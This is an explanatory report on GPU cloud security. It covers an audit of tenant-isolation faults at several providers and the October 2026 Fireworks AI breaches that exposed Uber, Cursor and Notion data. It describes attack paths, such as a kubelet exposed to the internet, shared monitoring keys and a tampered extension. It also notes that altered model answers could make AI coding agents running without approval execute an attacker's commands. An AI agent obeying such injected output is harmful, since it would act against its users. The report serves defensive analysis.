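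Limited membership would have stopped the testers from reaching other customers' servers, but it might not have hidden the list, because limited members can still query the subnet manager. A separate secret, the subnet administration key, protects the list. Nanos and colleagues told the provider to delete the default partition key and change the administration key. Oracle keeps the default partition because the subnet manager needs it, but makes every customer a limited member and requires the administration key for sensitive requests.

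The subnet manager sets the management key on each network card and switch, and the device then ignores any attempt to change its settings without the key. At the lower protection levels in NVIDIA's security guidelines, other devices can still read some settings without the key, while at the higher levels the device rejects every request that lacks it. Oracle gives each device a different management key and changes the keys daily.

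The testers found a second cluster with no management key at all. Their own four servers couldn't communicate over InfiniBand, but the testers could discover 80 servers on the network. The provider said it hadn't finished setting up the cluster because it was rushing to hand it over. An ordinary customer would have complained about the broken connection within hours, but might never have noticed the 80 servers.

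Even correct partitions can fail if one customer can impersonate another. The subnet manager assigns cards to partitions by their hardware identifiers, and Oracle found that a customer with administrator rights can change a card's identifier. Oracle therefore records at the factory which card belongs at which switch port, and the subnet manager disables any port where the wrong identifier appears.

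NVIDIA concedes that providers underuse these protections because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. It now offers security profiles that a provider can turn on with one click, and a tool that checks the settings and suggests fixes. The provider still has to choose the right profile, because Bare Metal Cloud sets up partitions but only Secured Bare Metal Cloud adds the full set of management keys and limits on requests.

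### One key to everyone's measurements

Another provider gave its customers a dashboard made with Grafana, a program that draws charts, using measurements from Prometheus, a program that collects and stores them. At first, the testers' dashboard also showed a machine that belonged to someone else. The provider corrected this, but the testers then found that the dashboard used a key that gave access to every customer's measurements and logs, so customers were separated only by what the dashboard displayed.

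The insurer would have the same problem if its website showed each policyholder only their own letters but gave every visitor's browser a password to the whole archive.

The testers used the key and saw data from banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The data included project names, firewall measurements, how busy the GPUs were, how many requests a customer's model received and how quickly it began to answer. The insurer's letters would not normally appear in such measurements. Logs are riskier because they contain whatever a program writes to them, and a program that fails while reading a letter might record part of it.

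Prometheus should have accepted only a key limited to one customer's data. The provider's first mistake would then have produced an empty chart instead of one showing the other customer's machine.

### A control plane with several tenants

A third provider ran several customers on one Kubernetes cluster using vCluster, an open-source tool that gives each customer what looks like its own control plane. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) distinguishes "shared nodes", where different customers' containers run on the same servers, from "private nodes", where each customer has separate servers. The provider had chosen shared nodes.

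The testers first noticed that they could see the names of other customers' workspaces and details of the servers. They then found three more faults:

- All the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date.
- The provider had not correctly enforced a rule blocking network traffic between customers by default.
- Anyone on the internet could reach the kubelet, the program on each server that starts and manages containers.

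Together, these faults gave the testers three possible ways to steal another customer's credentials or run code in its account. They built one in an afternoon. To avoid attacking a real customer, they asked the provider for a second account and ran code in it from the first.

One customer on that cluster was a well-known inference company that sold access to open models through OpenRouter. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and perhaps changed the answers. Some programmers let AI coding agents run commands without approval, so a changed answer could have made an agent run the attacker's commands on a programmer's computer, even if the programmer had never heard of the GPU cloud with the fault.

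vCluster replied that its documentation tells providers to use private nodes for customers who don't trust each other. That is a fair defence of its current product. But private nodes became generally available only in August 2025, and the provider's software was more than two years old, so its version probably didn't offer them. The provider had to update before it could follow the advice. According to Nanos and colleagues, it took several months and repeated reminders to do so. vCluster says it helped the provider move to a safer design before SemiAnalysis published.

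Private nodes alone would not have fixed everything. They keep an attacker who escapes from a container off servers running other customers' containers, but they don't hide a kubelet from the internet. vCluster itself says that each customer's servers also need a separate network.

### A network card that trusts the server

Providers often rely on the DPU, the server's programmable network card, to isolate customers from one another. According to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, the DPU models of its BlueField cards ship in a "host-trusted" mode, in which the server's administrator also manages the card. This suits a company that owns its servers, because the same staff manage both.

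NVIDIA's default setting trusts the server's administrator. On a rented bare-metal server, the administrator is the customer, whom the provider bought the card to restrict.

In this mode, the server has a private connection to the card's processor. Through it, the administrator can install a new operating system on the card. By default, the administrator can also switch the card to a mode in which it works as an ordinary network card and its processor does nothing. A customer could use either method to remove the firewall rules that limit what it can reach.

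NVIDIA's alternative, zero-trust mode, can close the private connection and restrict firmware installation from the server. The server's administrator can't turn this mode off. The provider controls the card through the card's own operating system or a management controller.

Nanos and colleagues looked for the private connection at only a few providers and found it on at least one server. They do not describe using it to change a card.

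### What reinstalling a server leaves behind

When a bare-metal customer leaves, the provider normally reinstalls the operating system on the server's drive. That doesn't change the DPU, which has its own storage, so the insurer could receive a DPU that the previous customer altered.

Under NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, part of its requirements for AI clouds, providers must erase all data drives, wipe GPU memory, and reset the TPM and the server's start-up settings between customers. The document also covers "any persistent or volatile memory", which could include a DPU's storage, but it never names the DPU. A provider whose checklist included only the named items would miss that storage.

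Nanos and colleagues recommend reinstalling both the card's operating system and its firmware between customers, as a second layer of protection behind zero-trust mode. If a customer gets around that mode, the reinstallation should remove any changes they made before the next customer arrives.

Nanos and colleagues link the recycling of machines between customers to a lack of automation. In its November 2025 ratings, SemiAnalysis reported that CoreWeave boots every server from a clean system image over the network before another customer can use it. CoreWeave also blocks the server's operating system from reaching the BMC.

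### The missing second layer

Each of the four faults was dangerous mainly because nothing else stood behind the control that failed.

| Fault | Control that should have held | Second layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full membership of the default partition | Limited membership | An administration key that protects the list of members |
| One key to all measurements | A key limited to one customer | Separate storage for each customer's measurements |
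| Several customers on the same servers | Private nodes | Separate networks, with traffic between customers blocked by default |
| A DPU that trusts the server | Zero-trust mode | Fresh software on the card for each customer |

In the audit's container escape test, a virtual machine served as a second layer and kept the escape from reaching the physical server.

Hedgehog's *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* argues that protections on the servers will always fail eventually because staff make mistakes, so the network should enforce the separation. Hedgehog sells software that does this. The argument supports adding network enforcement as a second layer, but not relying on it alone, since both InfiniBand faults were in the network. Hedgehog's answer is to have software generate the network settings from a short description that people can check.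 That would prevent many typing mistakes, but a mistake in the description would spread to every switch.

The other recommended fixes are less ambitious. Nanos and colleagues advise providers to update to the minimum safe versions, block customers' access to the BMCs and DPUs, and stop relying on containers alone. They also say a provider's employees shouldn't be able to open a customer's logs without permission.

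### Why large AI labs rent whole clusters

A lab that rents an entire cluster shares its servers with no other tenants. If the provider also gives the lab its own back-end network and control plane, a fault like the one that made 532 endpoints visible would reveal only the lab's own machines. The lab still needs some separation inside the cluster because, as SemiAnalysis points out, tenants hire interns and consultants and work with partner companies, and not all of them should see everything.

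Labs restrict the provider's access to limit the damage from stolen provider credentials. On the second InfiniBand cluster, the provider had a single key that gave administrator rights on every server without a password. A thief with that key could have copied the weights from all of them. If the provider can only read the lab's monitoring data, its staff can still diagnose a broken GPU, but a thief with a stolen staff account can't install software. The lab's own engineers then have to do repairs that the provider would otherwise do.

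The insurer can't justify renting a whole cluster to train on 200,000 letters, but it can ask the provider to disconnect the eight back-end network cards it doesn't need. On bare metal, it can also read the DPU's mode from the server. SemiAnalysis offers a free program that compares a rented machine's software with the current minimum versions. The program can't inspect the control plane or the provider's monitoring system, so the insurer has to ask the provider about those.

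### How far to trust the results

The four findings come from only one or two providers each, so they can't establish the claim about "most" providers in the audit's title, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. The testers audited 25 providers, equal to about 12% of the 209 that SemiAnalysis was tracking in November 2025, and didn't choose them at random. The DPU result is the weakest because it is based on only a handful of providers. If that handful had been five randomly chosen providers and one had failed, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from 0.5% to 72%.

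The sample could make providers look better or worse than they are. Before the 2025 ratings, SemiAnalysis sent providers its criteria, and some then hurried to patch serious flaws they had just learned about. Ordinary customers' machines may have been less carefully prepared. But rushing to prepare a test cluster contributed to the second InfiniBand fault, which a finished cluster might not have had.

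One of the best-known results, apparently the one involving 532 endpoints, seems to be older than the audit. Nanos and colleagues say that the test took place in November 2025 and that the provider's marketing team objected in April 2026 to a sentence about visible endpoints. The team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase the sentence because it could damage the brand, and said that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis corrected the date of the test and kept the finding.

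The audit doesn't name the vulnerable providers, so a customer can't tell whether its own provider was among them. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026), an earlier update to the ratings, named FPT Smart Cloud in Vietnam and Ori, which has since become part of Radiant, as having wrongly configured partition and administration keys. SemiAnalysis tested FPT in November 2025 and Ori twice that autumn. Either could be the provider in the 532-endpoint case, which the audit doesn't identify.

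SemiAnalysis also has commercial interests. It sells GPU price data and market research, and its ratings can affect which provider wins a contract. vCluster tells providers that their scores come up in sales conversations, and the security criteria name vCluster as an example of acceptable isolation. Executives at Dell and Supermicro, which sell servers to GPU clouds, have publicly endorsed the ratings. None of this shows that anyone paid for a good result. The marketing team's statement that engineers had fixed the keys also supports the InfiniBand finding, and vCluster accepts the account of the shared control plane.

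### Earlier ratings and the hyperscalers

ClusterMAX 2.0, the November 2025 edition of the ratings, reported similar faults. At many providers, testers with a supposedly isolated cluster of two or four servers could see far more than their own 16 or 32 endpoints. More than a dozen providers were vulnerable to the NVIDIAScape container escape. The 2026 audit gives no comparable count, so the two reports can't show whether security improved.

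The ratings are a poor guide to security because they compare providers with one another in ten categories, and security is only one of them. Fluidstack received the second-highest rating, Gold, even though its test cluster was vulnerable to NVIDIAScape. It patched the cluster within minutes of hearing about the flaw, which is better evidence of how quickly its engineers respond than of how well it keeps up with routine updates. Security problems can still lower a rating, and they kept FPT out of the Silver tier.

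CoreWeave was the only provider in the top tier, Platinum, and SemiAnalysis called it the only neocloud with a hyperscaler's approach to security. AWS and Google were in the Silver tier, below several neoclouds, but that result reflects price, support and ease of use as well as security.

The 2026 audit offers direct evidence about hyperscalers by comparing Microsoft's Azure with an unnamed Bronze-tier provider. Azure passed all four version checks, and the Bronze provider failed all four. One of the Bronze provider's outdated programs had a flaw that could let a malicious container take over the host. However, Azure's NVIDIA driver was older than the minimum version in other tests. In 2025, SemiAnalysis had called Azure's security "rock solid", citing Microsoft's reputation and its government customers. Oracle describes stronger InfiniBand protection than the testers found at the two faulty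 clusters, but that is Oracle's own account.

Hyperscalers probably do better on average, because they have more security staff and have rented servers to strangers for longer. The Azure result shows why the insurer should still check the version on its own machine.

### Who could have closed the gaps

The providers could have prevented all four faults with existing settings and software. NVIDIA could have made the InfiniBand and DPU faults less likely by choosing safer defaults and publishing clearer instructions earlier.

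A customer could have detected some of these faults. The testers found the InfiniBand faults with standard tools, including a set the provider had already installed. But a customer that looks for other people's machines may break its contract, so the insurer should get written permission first. It would be safer for the provider to open two accounts of its own and regularly test whether one can reach the other.

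The providers were also responsible for the repairs, and each eventually made or confirmed them. The insurer can't learn from the audit whether anyone else had found the same faults first.

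## The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

A break-in at a cloud provider can harm its tenants' customers, who may never have heard of the provider. Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. It runs open-weight models for other companies and rents some of its machines from an outside cloud provider. Uber, the coding company Cursor and the workspace company Notion each traced a loss of its users' data to Fireworks.

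### What Fireworks reported

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to the company's first bulletin, as summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the attacker had reached environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers used these variables in jobs that test models, and some of the variables contained API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to other systems. At that point, Fireworks had no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic.

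Fireworks revised this description on 9 November, after hiring Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, to investigate. The attacker had also seen account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete models. By mid-November, Fireworks had not explained how the attacker obtained its internal credentials.

The other breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The intruder used this provider to reach Fireworks' development machines on 24 October, according to a company statement quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The intruder then ran an unauthorised program there, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files,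 some with customer data, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026).

Fireworks says it has found no impact on its inference service, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). Cursor says its live requests were safe. But customers had also given Fireworks stored data for other purposes, including old conversations with AI models, and attackers took some of this data.

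### What each party had handed on

| | Uber | Cursor | Notion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the end user gave the company | A driving licence | Sessions with a coding agent | Chats with Notion's AI |
| What the company gave Fireworks | Access to a cloud environment with licence data | A key to a read-only storage area | Chat transcripts to classify |
| What Fireworks put on the outside provider's machines | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Possibly the transcripts |
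| How far the attacker got | Licence images and personal details | Cursor's internal tools and its extension store | The transcripts |

Uber's loss fits the 6 October breach, because the attacker read Uber's data the next day. Notion's dates fit the 24 October breach better, although Notion does not say which breach exposed its data. Cursor says only that Fireworks exposed its key. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

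#### Uber

Fireworks told Uber on 9 October that someone had used compromised credentials, and Uber cut its data connections. Four days later, Uber found that the attacker had accessed drivers' personal information, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026).

The first public figures covered only three states. EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026) added up 1,873 people in Rhode Island, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 3,430 in South Carolina, or 7,870 in all. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) gives a later national total of 149,346. The attacker took images of licences as well as names, addresses, birth dates and licence numbers. Uber said in its notice of 10 November that it had not found any misuse of the data.

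The attacker read Uber's data a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and two days before Fireworks told Uber. An immediate warning might have prevented the theft, if Fireworks already knew that Uber's data was at risk.

#### Cursor

The attack on Cursor spread furthest. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how it progressed:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area with records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to train models on them. The attacker obtained the key and copied the records.
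2. A few records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to enter some of the online tools that Cursor's staff use.
3. In those tools, the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension store.

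The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received it. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set up remote login. This failed on most machines because it required administrator rights that the extension didn't have.

Cursor says the stolen data included session records for fewer than 0.05% of users and API credentials for fewer than 0.01% of customers. These percentages understate the damage, because a read-only key gave the attacker the means to change software that thousands of other people might install.

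#### Notion

Notion used Fireworks to classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says the breach affected less than 1% of workspaces.

Fireworks first contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November, about data that turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have real customer data too. It confirmed which dataset was affected on 8 November, 15 days after the break-in to its development machines.

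For most affected workspaces, the transcripts did not have labels showing who wrote them or where they came from. Missing labels protect users less when the text itself identifies people, as a contract with both parties' names does. Notion advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and replace any passwords or keys they had typed into its AI.

### The resale of stolen model access

Fireworks attributes the attacks to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice called LLMjacking. The attacker steals a company's credentials for a model service and lets paying buyers use them to send prompts. The service then bills the company for the buyers' use.

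Greig reports figures from Google's threat researchers and its security subsidiary Mandiant, which responded to several such cases in 2026. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day at some organisations and totalled $1 million at others before they cut off access. Some groups now only break in and hand the access to others to resell.

A spending limit can reduce this loss. Suppose the insurer normally spends $200 a day on an inference service and sets a daily limit of $400. If a thief used its key for five days, the insurer's bill for those days could not exceed $2,000. Without a limit, it could reach $500,000 at the rate Google observed.

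The attribution is Fireworks' own claim, and Bot Mutiny could not check it. It is also less certain for the 24 October breach. According to Claims Journal, Fireworks linked a criminal group to the early October breach but gave no information about who was responsible for the later one. Stealing API keys fits the motive of reselling model access well, but drivers' dates of birth aren't needed for that, so the attribution gives drivers little reason to think their data is safe from fraud.

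### Duties along the chain

The providers' responsibility documents divide duties between a provider and its direct customer. If Microsoft's division applied here, Uber and Cursor would have been responsible for deciding what Fireworks could access, and Fireworks for protecting its own systems.

The documents mostly deal with keys that a provider issues to its customer, but Uber and Cursor were customers that had given their provider access. Cursor could restrict or cancel its key but couldn't see how Fireworks stored it, and Fireworks could lose a key it hadn't created. CoSAI's principle of one accountable party for each component is hard to apply to such a key. It would be clearer to make Fireworks accountable for storing the key and Cursor for everything a thief could do with it.

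On 24 October, Fireworks was itself a customer, renting machines from an outside provider. Under a division of responsibility like AWS's, the provider would be responsible for its infrastructure and Fireworks for the data it put on the rented machines. If Notion's transcripts were on those machines, Notion depended on a provider that Fireworks had chosen. To protect itself, Notion would have needed a contract with Fireworks that limited where Notion's data could go and required prompt notice of a breach at any subcontractor.

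Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) reports that Michal Komorski, a former Uber driver, filed a proposed class action over the Uber data on 17 November. The complaint names only Fireworks and alleges that it was responsible for controlling access to the cloud storage. David, however, cites Uber's notice to Iowa's attorney general, which describes an environment that Uber built for its vendor. If that is right, Uber probably had considerable control over what the stolen credentials could open.

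### What the customers could have done

Cursor had already limited its key to reading one storage area, so the attacker could copy the records but not alter them. Cursor could have reduced the damage further by searching the records for credentials before sharing them. It has since extended this scanning to more of its internal data.

Credentials that expire quickly give a thief less time to use them. If Uber's vendor credentials had expired after an hour, a copy stolen on 6 October would have been useless on 7 October. The attacker would then have needed continuing access to Fireworks' systems to steal new credentials.

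Customers can also restrict a key to their provider's network addresses, so that it doesn't work from a thief's computer. After the attack, Cursor added such restrictions where its service providers allowed them. These restrictions would not stop an intruder who works from inside the provider, as the one on Fireworks' development machines did.

The most reliable protection is to leave less data with the provider. Suppose the insurer sends an inference company 200 letters a day for classification. A thief can find at most 1,400 letters if the insurer deletes each one after a week, but 73,000 after a year if it never deletes any. Cursor's storage area still held records from 2025, which nobody could have stolen if Cursor had deleted them when the training work ended.

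Notion disconnected quickly, but it could not recall files that the attackers had already copied. After deleting its own data at Fireworks, it had to rely on Fireworks to supply the affected dataset. A company that rehearses a disconnection should therefore practise saving a record of what the provider held, and should know which of its own features will stop working. Cursor temporarily turned off more services than the evidence required, which disrupted its product.

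### Protections that would not have helped

Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that the attacker escaped from a container or spied on a neighbouring GPU. In the 6 October breach, the attacker used valid credentials, so most of the hardware protections described earlier would have made no difference.

| Protection | Why it would not have stopped the theft |
| --- | --- |
| Hardware root of trust | The attacker did not need to change any firmware |
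| Whole GPU or dedicated server | The attacker did not need to share hardware with the victim |
| Confidential computing on the GPU | It protects data during processing, but the attacker copied stored keys and files |
| Attested inference | The customers had given Fireworks the data outside the live inference service |
| Zero data retention | It covers prompts and answers, not files that a customer shares for later use |
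| Ordinary storage encryption | The storage system decrypts files for anyone with valid credentials |

David adds that a SOC 2 report does not show what an AI vendor holds or what else the vendor can reach, which is what mattered to all three companies.

The 24 October breach is harder to classify, because the public accounts do not explain how the attackers got into the outside cloud provider. They may have stolen a password there too, or exploited a failure of isolation between tenants. If they came in through the hypervisor, confidential virtual machines could have protected data in the development machines' memory, but only until the attackers could run programs inside those machines.

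### Prevention, detection and repair

Fireworks was best placed to prevent the 6 October breach. It could have protected its internal credentials better and prevented any one of them from giving access to several customers' secrets. Fireworks and its cloud provider shared responsibility for the 24 October breach, since Fireworks decided what customer data to keep on development machines.

Fireworks itself discovered that its credentials were being misused, and Cursor's monitoring detected the attacker in its systems. Uber's alerts never fired, according to David. Alerts that look only for failed logins or unknown accounts will miss an attacker using a vendor's valid credentials, so a customer should also watch for unusually large downloads. A bait credential among Cursor's records might have exposed the attacker sooner, because it tried the credentials it found.

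Fireworks and its customers can cancel stolen keys, and Cursor has replaced every credential in use across its internal systems, but the drivers can't replace their names or dates of birth. Uber has offered them free credit monitoring and fraud assistance if they enrol within 90 days of the date of their letter.
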